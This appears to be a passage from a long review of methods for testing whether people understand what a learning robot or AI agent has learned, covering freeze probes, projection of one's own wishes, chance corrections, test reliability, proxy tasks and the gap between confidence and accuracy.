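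Carla gets 1 for naming and ordering the features. Her predicted detour gets 0.38 on a scale from the worst of the three routes to the best, so her composite is 0.69. Dan gets 1 for his route. His answer about features, "the window, then a short route", shares one element out of five with the arm's reward and gets 0.2, so his composite is 0.6. The composites make both seem to understand the arm fairly well, and don't show that Carla needs practice with routes and Dan needs someone to tell him about the laptop.

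Weighting the scores equally does not give them equal influence either. Across the two grids in the information-bottleneck study, the best-demonstration score fell by 2.19 for each unit of distortion and the feature-ranking score by 0.92. In a simple average of the two, 70% of the response to distortion would come from best demonstration, although it correlated less strongly with distortion than feature ranking did. In the colour setting the share would be 61%, even though the fall in best demonstration there could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Rescaling each score by its spread among the participants would even out the scores' influence, but then a person's combined score would depend on who else took part.

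A composite is easier to defend when the researcher chooses its weights for a particular use before collecting any data. In an experiment on whether people can safely share a table with the arm, the researcher could reasonably give most of the weight to predicted routes. If a task needs both kinds of understanding, as teaching often does, an average can hide a low score on one of them. The lower of the two scores is then more useful, which is 0.38 for Carla and 0.2 for Dan.

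## How can understanding be tested while the robot is still working or learning?

Researchers can test understanding during a task with freeze probes, which pause the task to ask questions. They score each answer against what the robot had learned by that pause, because its weights can change with every correction. A test at the end of a lesson can't show what the owner of the coffee-carrying arm believed ten minutes earlier, when they decided to push it.

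### Three levels of awareness

The method comes from research on pilots and other people who operate complex machines. As cockpits became more automated, pilots needed help keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. Researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. The usual definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also uses this definition.

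At the kitchen table, the owner might perceive that the mug is 20 centimetres from the laptop, comprehend that the arm is passing so close because it gives more weight to a short route, and project that it will do the same on the next run.

### Pausing the task

Endsley's test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It starts with a task analysis, in which the researcher lists the person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information needed for each decision at all three levels. For example, an owner teaching the arm has to decide whether to correct it, so they need to know where the mug is, what the arm has learned about the laptop, and where the arm will go if nobody steps in. The researcher then turns these needs into questions.

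The researcher pauses the task at random moments, blanks the displays, asks some of the questions and then resumes the task. People can't prepare for the random pauses, and with the displays hidden they have to answer from what they already know. Asking at once also avoids the problems of asking afterwards, which *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a short guide to the method, lists as limited memory, reconstruction and a tendency to overgeneralise. Software records the state of the task at each pause, and the researcher scores the answers against that record.

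### From aircraft to AI systems

Sanneman and Shah adapted the three levels to AI systems in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022). In their version, perception covers what the system did or is doing, comprehension covers why, and projection covers what it will do next or would do if something changed. They divide projection into forward simulation, which is predicting the result of a change, and backward reasoning, which is working out what would produce a given result.

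SAFE-AI puts a system's goals, costs and rewards under comprehension. An earlier framework by Chen and colleagues put goals under perception, but Sanneman and Shah moved them because a goal can explain an agent's actions. Sanneman's thesis presents SAFE-AI alongside the scores for feature alignment and policy alignment. SAFE-AI's levels match these scores fairly well, since a question about weights tests comprehension and a question about a future route tests projection.

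Some comprehension questions, however, are not about the objective. In Sanneman and Shah's example, an engineer monitors a rover on another planet. Their three sample questions are about the rover's battery level, the power it needs to reach the next site, and whether it has enough power to get there and finish its work. The engineer could answer all three correctly without knowing which rocks earn the rover the most reward.

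### Freeze probes for the mug robot

Suppose partway through a lesson, the arm gives a weight of 0.4 to distance from the laptop and 0.6 to keeping its route short. The researcher pauses the lesson and asks four questions. Later, the owner guides the arm along a route that is 0.8 metres further from the laptop and no longer than the one it had planned. With a step size of 0.5, this correction raises the laptop weight to 0.8. The researcher pauses the next run and asks the same questions.

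| Level | Question | Answer at first pause | Answer at second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How far is the mug from the laptop? | 0.2 metres | 0.9 metres |
| Comprehension | Which earns the arm more reward, staying a metre further from the laptop or saving a metre of travel? | Saving a metre of travel | Staying a metre further away |
| Projection (forward) | The detour stays a metre from the laptop and saves nothing. The shortcut passes over the laptop and saves a metre. Which would the arm take? | The shortcut (0.6 against 0.4) | The detour (0.8 against 0.6) |
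| Projection (backward) | How much travel would the shortcut have to save for the arm to prefer it to the detour? | More than 0.67 metres | More than 1.33 metres |

Only the last three answers depend on the learned objective. An owner who doesn't know what the arm has learned could still answer every perception question correctly, so a total score across all the levels would overstate how well they understand its objective.

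The researcher has to score each answer against θ_R, the robot's learned weights, as they were when the lesson paused. If the researcher used the weights from the end of the lesson, an owner who correctly said "the shortcut" at the first pause would lose a mark. If the researcher used θ*, the weights that describe what the owner wants, an owner who wants the arm to avoid the laptop would wrongly get a mark for saying "the detour".

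Some robots update their weights only after a run ends, so if the researcher pauses one just after a push, the old weights are still the right answer. The safest approach is therefore to save the weights at every pause and stop the robot from learning until the person has answered. If the robot holds a probability distribution over weights, the researcher should save the whole distribution.

### Probes in a Minecraft team

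In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) used freeze probes to compare explanations of a software teammate in the video game Minecraft. The teammate gathered materials and made parts for a house that a human player was building. It chose its actions with a small decision tree, a branching series of tests on the state of the game, and changed trees as the building moved through five phases. As with the arm, the right answer could change from one pause to the next.

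Forty-eight people each watched three sessions of about ten minutes. One session had no explanation, another showed a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. Each session paused every two minutes for multiple-choice questions. Comprehension questions were about what the teammate could do and which features its policy considered. Projection questions covered its next action, what it would do if the inputs were different, and what would make it take a particular action.

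The explanations did not significantly affect perception, probably because people could already see both players' screens. Both explanations improved comprehension, the tree more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved projection. Sanneman and Shah describe similar results from earlier studies by Chen and colleagues, in which people comprehended and predicted an agent better when its display showed more about it.

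The Minecraft scores are weaker evidence about how well people understand a robot's objective. The researchers wrote the teammate's policy by hand, so it had no learned reward for people to understand. The tree also displayed the answers to some of the questions, as the score bars did in the Pac-Man tests. The pauses came every two minutes, so people could predict them.

### Does the pause change the answer?

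Interrupting people with questions may change how they do the task. Endsley (1995) tested this in two studies, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, and concluded that the questions were not intrusive. Paleja and colleagues were more cautious. When 30 people built the house with the teammate in a second experiment, the researchers left the questions out, citing evidence that interruptions distract people, raise stress and make failure more likely.

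Because of their caution, the comprehension scores and the building times came from different people. The 13 slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation, while the 17 faster builders took longer when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the faster builders lost more by attending to the explanation than they gained from it. The second experiment had no probes, so we can't tell whether the people who understood the teammate best also worked best with it.

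Endsley's result doesn't settle whether questions affect how people teach a robot. A question about the laptop can remind the owner that the laptop matters, and they may then push the arm away from it on the next run. The question would then have changed the robot's weights as well as the owner's beliefs. Researchers could measure this effect by questioning some owners only at the end and comparing their corrections with everyone else's. Drawing each set of questions from a larger pool, as Paleja and colleagues did, makes it harder for people to guess which topics will come up.

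Pausing a real robot arm to test someone's understanding can itself mislead them. An owner who sees the arm stop beside a laptop may take this for caution. Pausing at random times helps, because the arm will also stop where there is nothing to be cautious about.

Hiding the displays also means a wrong answer may be due to forgetting. This is a serious problem for questions about the mug's position, which changes every second, but less so for questions about the objective. Someone who believes the arm avoids laptops won't stop believing it when a screen goes blank. But if the owner normally works with the weights on display, hiding them tests the owner on something they never need to remember.

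It is also uncertain how well SAGAT scores predict performance. Sanneman and Shah recommend SAGAT partly because Endsley found that it predicts performance well. Her review covered published studies of SAGAT and other measures of situation awareness, but she averaged only the correlations that were at least marginally significant, which gave 0.46 overall. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers and got 0.29. Situation awareness would then account for about 8% of the variation in performance, rather than 21%.

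The filter guarantees a respectable average correlation whatever the true correlation is, because the typical study had 24 participants, and a correlation in a sample that small must reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant. Bakdash and colleagues did not examine whether pauses disrupt people, so their criticism does not affect Endsley's other finding. But it does make an owner's good score on freeze probes only modest evidence that they will teach the arm well.

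### Asking without a pause

Another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. Since people can look up some of the answers, researchers also measure response time. Someone who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond faster.

Endsley's averages were 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, but both went through the same filter, so they are weak evidence of which method predicts performance better.

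Asking questions without pausing the arm works better for testing what the owner knows about its objective than about its position, because a glance at the table shows where the mug is but not the weights in the objective. But the owner has to answer while watching a moving cup of coffee, so a slow answer may only mean that they were busy. The arm might also learn something between the question and the answer, which would leave the researcher with two versions of the objective to score the answer against.

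A compromise is to ask questions between runs, when there is nothing to interrupt. Researchers can also wait until the end and have people rate their own awareness. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared this method with freeze probes in a military planning task in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. Such ratings come too late to show when a belief changed.

### Watching a robot learn

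Hilpert and colleagues asked their questions at several stages of a robot's training. They saved the policies of the cleaning robot and the medication robot at regular intervals, recorded each saved policy in action, and divided the recordings into early, middle and late clips. After each clip, the 34 observers estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. They also answered open questions about its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. With four questions on each of six clips, the study collected 816 answers.

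The four topics came from the earlier interviews, in which nine people simply talked about what they saw. Of the 264 statements in those interviews, 50 were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. A researcher who waits for people to bring up a robot's goals may therefore hear little about them.

Observers judged progress well. Their estimates rose from clip to clip, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the medication robot faster later, which matched the rewards the robots were earning. By the last clips, observers had almost stopped commenting that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings.

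A person can see that a robot has learned a lot and still be wrong about what it has learned. Even an arm that ignores the laptop moves more smoothly and purposefully as training goes on. Because the observers already knew the robots' rewards, the study can't show how often people make this mistake. Observers also rated all four topics as more relevant in later clips. They may have come to see the topics as more important, or the repeated questions may have drawn their attention to them.

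### Tracking beliefs about values that change

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) scored people's beliefs about robots' values while the robots were still learning those values. Each participant commanded three simulated robot scouts that had to find a safe path across an unknown map. Only the participant knew how much each of four goals mattered: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. In each round, every scout proposed a move, the participant accepted or rejected each proposal, and the scouts updated their shared estimate of how much each goal mattered.

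After every second round, participants set four sliders to show how important they thought each goal currently was to the scouts. The sliders always added up to 100%. A game lasted about 16 rounds, so each person answered roughly eight times. The scouts did not use these answers, so the answers could not directly change what they learned.

Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order of the sliders with the order of the scouts' weights at that moment. This measure compares pairs, much as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. Like other scores based only on order, it ignores the size of the weights. It also can't be used at the start of a game, when the scouts give every goal 25% and there is no order to match.

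After removing 13 outliers, the researchers analysed results from 135 people in three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals and understood the scouts no better at the end than at the beginning (p = 0.78). The second group also read a brief explanation of each proposal's main benefit. Their scores improved and levelled off about three quarters of the way through. The third group also read about the drawbacks and how the scouts' weights were changing. Their scores levelled off by the halfway point and stayed higher than those of both other groups after that. This group also spent longer on the game (32 minutes on average, against 21 for the first group), which may have helped.

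A rising score doesn't necessarily mean people are learning about the robot. Suppose a participant always sets the sliders to the true values, assuming the scouts have already learned them. As the scouts' estimate gets closer to the truth, this person's score rises, although their answer never changes. By the end, the scouts' estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.2 in the proposals-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Participants who used this strategy would have finished with those average scores.

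The strategy probably doesn't explain the whole result. The scouts' estimates had settled a quarter of the way through the game, but people with full explanations kept improving until halfway. They also understood the scouts better than people with brief explanations did, even though the scouts in both groups had learned roughly equally well. A more direct check is to see which objective a person's answer matches when the true and learned objectives differ.

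Comparing an answer with the robot's earlier weights can also show whether a person's understanding is out of date. In the mug example, an owner who says "the shortcut" at the second pause is wrong, but would have been right at the first. They may have understood the arm well and missed its last update, which is a case of teacher-model drift. An owner who was wrong at both pauses needs more help than being told about that update.

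In the scouts experiment, full explanations improved people's understanding, but this did not help the scouts learn. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention left to use what they knew. They also note that three accept-or-reject decisions allow only eight combinations of feedback per round, so a rough idea of the scouts' values may have been enough to choose the best one. An owner who can push a robot arm in any direction has many more corrections to choose from, so a more accurate belief could help more.

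## What can make a good score misleading?

People who know nothing about a robot can still score well on a test about it. The simplest way is projection, which means assuming the robot will do what they would want it to do and answering accordingly. If the owner of the coffee-carrying arm has taught it fairly well, their wishes will match its behaviour in most arrangements of the table, and the mistakes that matter will be in the few arrangements where the two differ.

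### Answering with your own wishes

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested whether 300 people projected their own preferences onto an AI system. Participants first made nine choices for themselves, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose, on average, for a human user, and earned a bonus for getting close. In the giving task, people gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49.

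More generous people also expected the model to be more generous. Across the nine problems, each one-unit increase in a person's own choice went with a 0.15 to 0.49 unit increase in their prediction of the model's choice. Everyone was predicting the same number, so knowledge of the model can't explain this pattern. Memory of earlier answers doesn't fully explain it either, because people's generosity also predicted their answers to a giving problem they hadn't faced before. He et al. found no sign that people with more experience of AI projected their own choices onto the model much less.

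These participants had not watched the model make any choices, so the experiment shows people's starting assumptions, not what they would assume after an hour with a robot. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn each other's values, also offers some evidence against projection. Its 73 participants alternated between choosing and predicting. The correlations between the two roles ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was significant. But with only 73 participants, a study is more likely to miss a true correlation of 0.2 than to detect it.

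### Items that separate wishes from knowledge

The arm still has weights of 0.8 on distance from the laptop and 0.6 on shortness. Suppose its owner wants 0.7 and 0.4. A researcher sets up 20 arrangements of the detour and the shortcut, with the shortcut saving from 0.1 metres in the first to 2 metres in the last. The arm takes the shortcut only if it saves more than 1.33 metres, but the owner would want it to do so only if it saves more than 1.75 metres.

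The arm and the owner therefore agree on 16 arrangements and disagree on four, where the shortcut saves 1.4 to 1.7 metres. An owner who has never seen the arm move scores 80% by answering from their own wishes. Only the four disagreements can show that this owner doesn't know how the arm behaves.

Tests of other AI systems have the same problem when researchers pick items at random. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates understanding a task from understanding a model that performs it. The better the model, the harder it is to tell the two apart. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict models' answers. The main models were right about 81% of the time on film reviews and 83% on income records, so someone could have scored about as well by giving the correct answer each time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose items so that the model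 was wrong on half of them.

To find such items for the arm, the researcher scores both routes in every candidate arrangement with the arm's weights and again with the owner's, and keeps the arrangements where the higher-scoring route differs. In these arrangements, θ_R·Δφ and θ*·Δφ have opposite signs, where Δφ is the detour's features minus the shortcut's. Both preferences should also be reasonably strong. When the shortcut saves 1.4 metres, the arm prefers it by only 0.04. A saving of 1.5 metres makes a better question, because the arm then prefers the shortcut by 0.1 and the owner prefers the detour by 0.1.

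A test that uses only arrangements where the arm and the owner disagree is also flawed, because the right answer would always be "the shortcut". Adding four arrangements where both favour the detour fixes this.

| How the person answers | All 20 items | Four disagreements | Balanced eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the arm's weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses their own wishes | 80% | 0% | 50% |
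| Always says "detour" | 65% | 0% | 50% |
| Always says "shortcut" | 35% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The four added items should be close to the point where the arm's choice changes, with savings of 1 to 1.3 metres. Ana, who has the arm's weights the wrong way round, gets all four disagreements right but would get the added items wrong.

This method requires the researcher to know what the owner wants. The researcher can assign the goal in a laboratory, but in a home has to ask the owner, preferably about different arrangements from those in the test. Sanneman and Shah planned to choose their questions by information gain, which is how much each answer should reveal about the weights. That is a reasonable substitute when the owner's wishes are unknown, though it doesn't specifically target projection. If the arm has learned exactly what the owner wants, no arrangement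 can distinguish understanding from projection, and the researcher would have to test people on an arm with a different objective.

Another approach is to use a task that nobody has wishes about. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and coloured highlighting showed where to look. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, people averaged only 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. A task like this makes scores easier to interpret, but it can't show whether the arm's owner would set their own wishes aside.

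### Correcting for guesses

The standard correction for chance rescales a score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With two routes to choose from, 80% becomes 0.60. With four, it becomes 0.73. The 69% average in the wavy-line experiment becomes 0.38.

Correcting for guessing removes its average benefit, but one person can still score well by luck. Someone who guesses on 20 two-choice questions has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so a score of 15 is fair evidence that they know something. On four questions, a guesser has a 6% chance of a perfect score, so the four disagreements are too few to judge a single owner by.

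An average can also combine people who understand with people who are guessing. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many of the others scored near 50%. When Baer and colleagues asked those 23 what pattern the AI used, nine described the wrong one and two reported none. Some of these eleven may have understood the pattern but been unable to put it into words.

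Guessing can be harder to spot in scores based on lists. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. A language model matched each teacher's stated intention to a list of concepts, and the mismatch score was the share of the robot's newly learned concepts that the teacher had not named. A teacher who named every concept on the list would get a perfect score of 0 whenever the robot learned anything.

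In one of the paper's examples, a teacher means to teach shapes and colours, and the robot learns only colours. The paper gives the mismatch as 0.5, but the published formula gives 0. Dividing by the number of concepts named or learned, as the intersection-over-union score does, would give 0.5 and penalise people who name everything.

### What people know before they see the robot

Most people expect a robot to avoid walls and take reasonably short routes, so they can answer some test questions correctly without having watched it. To measure this effect, a researcher can give the same test to a control group that knows the task but has never seen the robot. If the control group scores 70% and people who watched the robot score 80%, watching added 10 points. Comparing the 80% with a chance score of 50% would overstate the gain as 30 points. The researcher can also use the control group's results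 to improve the test, because items that nearly everyone in the group gets right reveal little about what people learned from watching.

Researchers more often measure a baseline after people have seen some behaviour. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people saw 20 of a model's decisions without explanations and then predicted 10 more. They did well without explanations, and adding them generally didn't help. This baseline is enough to judge the explanations, but it can't show whether people had learned from the 20 examples or were relying on common sense.

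A low score is also ambiguous without a suitable control group. When Baer and colleagues moved the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right stretch of the line, accuracy fell to between 52% and 63%. Everyone in the experiment saw some highlighting, so the researchers could not tell whether the worst versions had misled people or had just failed to help them.

### When the test is also a lesson

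If the researcher shows the right answer after each question, the later questions measure what people have learned from the earlier ones. In the wavy-line experiment, feedback during practice raised the average score of the group with correct highlighting clearly above chance within seven items. Baer and colleagues therefore gave no feedback in the 20 test items that followed. In one of his experiments, Lee used this effect on purpose by giving people tests, feedback and extra demonstrations chosen to address their mistakes. Their later answers had 43% lower regret than those of people who saw only a fixed set of demonstrations.

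People can score better on a repeated test because of practice, even if they were never told the answers. Hase and Bansal had people study 16 examples, predict the model's output on new items, study the same examples again with explanations, and then repeat the predictions. They write that any improvement can come only from the explanations, but studying the examples twice and practising on the questions could also have helped. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much these helped.

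Scores can also rise through regression to the mean. Someone who did badly on the first test partly because of bad luck will probably do better on the second, even if they learned nothing. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest improvements came from groups that had started above the overall average or very close to it.

Using different items in the two tests prevents people from repeating remembered answers, but one set may be easier than the other. The usual solution is counterbalancing, in which half the owners get set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half get set B first. An easier set then raises the "before" and "after" averages equally.

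### How many items are enough?

An owner who would get 80% of all possible arrangements right will often score anywhere from 60% to 95% on a test of 20. Researchers describe this problem with reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that would persist if they took another test of the same kind. One way to estimate it is to split the test in half and correlate people's scores on the two halves. If r is the reliability of one test, the reliability of a test k times as long is

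k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If two ten-item halves correlate at 0.5, the full 20-item test has a reliability of 0.67. Reaching 0.8 would take about 40 items.

More questions of the same kind won't help if people's performance depends on the setting. Lee had 162 people make six predictions of agents' paths in each of three small grid worlds. The reliability of their average score across the three worlds was 0.37, which implies a correlation of about 0.16 between scores in any two worlds. By the same calculation, a researcher would need about 20 such worlds to reach a reliability of 0.8. With so few predictions per world, some of the inconsistency is probably noise.

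Low reliability is less serious when a researcher compares groups, because luck averages out over many people, but it still makes the results imprecise. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from only 39 test sessions, and most of their estimates of how much an explanation helped had margins of error of 8 to 12 percentage points. Two of the 20 estimates were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one.

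### From predictions to decisions

Predicting an AI's behaviour is often a proxy task, an artificial exercise that replaces the decision researchers care about. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same 24 photographs of food for both kinds of task. A simulated AI judged whether each plate's fat content was above some percentage, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

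In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation showed similar plates or ingredients. In the real task, a different group made the judgment themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time if they saw similar plates, but 48% of the time if they saw ingredients. The proxy task's results did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

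They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions can ignore them. That is plausible, but the proxy task also shared a weakness with the 20 table arrangements. It told participants the true fat content, so anyone who gave the true answer every time would have scored about 75%, more than the participants did. Only about a quarter of the items could distinguish knowledge of the AI from knowledge of the food. A proxy task with more of these items might have predicted the real decisions better.

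Later evidence also gives reason for caution. Hase and Bansal found that LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output, improved people's predictions on income records by 11 percentage points. But in a study described by AIhub, a website about AI research, LIME and two other popular methods did not improve the decisions of professional fraud analysts. The two studies used different people and data, so comparing them does not directly test the proxy. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who already had a strong feeling about the right answer discounted what the AI told them, which suggests one reason the benefit might disappear.

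Baer and colleagues argue that prediction tasks are a minimum requirement because explanations that don't help people predict an AI are unlikely to improve their decisions. The food experiment suggests, however, that an explanation might sometimes help people notice that an AI is wrong without helping them predict what it will do. For the arm, a more direct test would be to let the owner decide before each run whether to move the laptop. Also recording the owner's prediction would help show whether a bad decision came from a false belief about the arm or from a failure to act on a true one.

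### Grid worlds, online participants and chosen features

Lee's results did not always transfer even between grid worlds. Demonstrations designed to make the important differences easy to see helped people with the hardest predictions, but a later analysis found a significant benefit in only one of the three worlds. In that world, people who saw these demonstrations got 62% of the hardest predictions right, compared with 33% for people who saw less clear ones. The world had at most 25 squares, but people had to plan the whole route in advance to know whether picking up a skateboard was worth the trip. The homes and factories where robots work differ from all three worlds far more than those worlds differ from each other.

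The participants are also unusual. Baer and colleagues recruited people online who had at least a bachelor's degree, and half of them finished in just over 12 minutes. Hase and Bansal tested undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. A factory worker who has spent months beside a robot may know less about algorithms but much more about that machine. Online participants may also get outside help. In a study by He and colleagues, 11% of participants had copied text from the page, possibly to ask a chatbot. When these participants were excluded, the average predictions were even closer to what people had chosen for themselves.

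Researchers also usually choose which features the robot's reward can depend on. Sanneman and Shah limited their proposal to rewards that add up weighted features, and Richter and colleagues could credit a teacher only for concepts on their list. An owner at home has no such list, and the robot may respond to something that neither the owner nor the researcher has thought of. Scores from these experiments probably overstate how well owners would do there. The experiments are more useful for finding the kinds of mistakes people make, such as projection, which researchers can then look for in a real kitchen.

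## Do people who feel they understand the robot actually understand it?

People who feel they understand a robot often don't. In most experiments that measured both confidence and accuracy, people who felt surer about a robot or software agent were only slightly more likely to be right about it, and in some experiments they were no more likely to be right. For example, the owner of the coffee-carrying arm could fully agree with the statement "I could tell what the robot had learned" while wrongly believing that the arm avoids the laptop.

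Researchers still use such ratings because they can collect each one in seconds and don't have to work out a ground truth to score it against.

### Ways of asking

The shortest way to measure whether people feel they understand the robot is to ask one question after the task. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), 18 people used a joystick to work with a robot arm that tried to infer what they wanted. They then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the robot had "recognized the objective". A high rating means the person believes that θ_R matches θ*, but it doesn't show what they think θ_R is. *CoRI* (2025) instead used statements about the robot's behaviour, such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action."

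Longer questionnaires reduce the effect of a careless answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) presents one with 30 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some are positive ("I understood the agent's reasoning") and some negative ("I could not follow the agent's decision-making process"), so people can't get a high score by agreeing with everything. Researchers already had an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but Silva and colleagues point out that its designers did not intend it for untrained people.

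The best-known self-rating of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). People rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). An owner can therefore score higher on a day when the robot arm demands less attention, without understanding it any better.

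These ratings cover a whole session. If people instead rate their confidence in each prediction, a researcher can check whether the answers they were sure of were the ones they got right.

### Ninety per cent sure, sixty per cent right

Suppose Ella predicts which of two routes the arm will take for each of ten arrangements of the table. She says she is 90% sure each time and gets six right. Her calibration is poor, because her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 30 percentage points. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, since someone whose predictions each had a 90% chance of being right would get six or fewer only about once in 80 such tests.

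Ella was also as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, so her confidence can't help anyone find her mistakes. Farid has the same fault without being overconfident, since he also gets six right but says 60% every time. Gina is overconfident but doesn't have this fault. She says 95% for the six she gets right and 82.5% for the four she gets wrong.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
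|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Farid | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Gina | 95% | 82.5% | 90% | 60% | 0.27 |

Gina is as overconfident as Ella, but someone who knew her habits could use her confidence to pick out every one of her mistakes. Farid is not overconfident, yet his confidence doesn't help identify his mistakes.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. Gina does worse than that, even though her confidence separates her right and wrong answers perfectly. Researchers who want to know both whether more confident people are more often right and whether people overrate themselves should report a separate figure for each.

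Most studies have people rate their confidence in words, which makes overconfidence harder to measure because "confident" does not correspond to any agreed percentage. Researchers can still check whether confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones, but they can call people overconfident only when the confident answers have very low accuracy.

### Confidence in guesses about a goal

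In a 2025 experiment by Towers and colleagues, 100 people guessed which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. They rated their confidence in each answer, and later rated how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. They were confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers. They got 38% of those right and 31% of the rest, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

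| Explanation | Right, all answers | Right when confident | Right otherwise | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53% | 57% | 46% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 35% | 37% | 34% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 29% | 28% | 30% | 3.50 |
| Highlighted parts of the screen | 23% | 24% | 22% | 3.23 |

People found the description of the next action almost as helpful as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues suggest that people found the forecast difficult because it was the most technical of the four.

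Confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only with the videos, and even then 43% of the confident answers were wrong. The lack of a clear link with the other three explanations is not surprising, because people mostly did little better than guessing and couldn't tell which of their guesses were right. But they were still confident about roughly half of those answers, which is hard to explain except as overconfidence.

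### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Silva and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 286 people, who answered 14 common-sense questions with advice from a virtual agent that was wrong on five. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation for the advice, and an eighth saw none. Ratings of the agent's explainability had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with the number of right answers, so they accounted for about 2% of the variation in right answers.

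People who saw no explanations still gave an average total of 158 on a scale from 30 to 210, although two thirds of the statements were about the explanations. People who saw a probability for each possible answer gave an average of 145. A researcher who looked only at one group's average could easily mistake general goodwill for understanding.

The correlation of 0.15 may understate how much people knew about the agent, because the questions were about everyday situations. Someone could follow the agent's reasoning perfectly and still choose a wrong answer.

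Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, had 231 people predict the next moves of a simulated self-driving car in four traffic scenes, then predict again with an explanation of the car's policy. The explanation had the same content for everyone, but some people saw it as a decision tree, others as plain text, simplified text or program code.

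People with the tree got about one more prediction right out of four than people with either text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The simplified text did work relatively better for people with little computer science experience than for more experienced people. People who first watched the car crash had a worse attitude to the explained agent than people who watched it finish its drive, but there was no detectable difference in how well the two groups predicted its moves.

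Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that weights each prediction by confidence:

score = Σ(confidence × result) with the explanation − Σ(confidence × result) without it

The score multiplies the result of each prediction, +1 if right and −1 if wrong, by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1. Like the confidence score in the driving study by Huang and colleagues, it can rise just because people become less sure. Someone who gets one of the four predictions right both times gains 0.8 points if their confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The tree's advantage of one extra prediction is based on a count of right answers, so confidence doesn't affect it.

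Preferences can also match performance on average but not for every individual. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), 17 people directed a virtual car through a city with an assistant whose advice was sometimes faulty. As a group, they preferred explanations in ordinary language, and they accepted faulty advice less often with these than with highlighted images. But several people preferred the format with which they performed worst.

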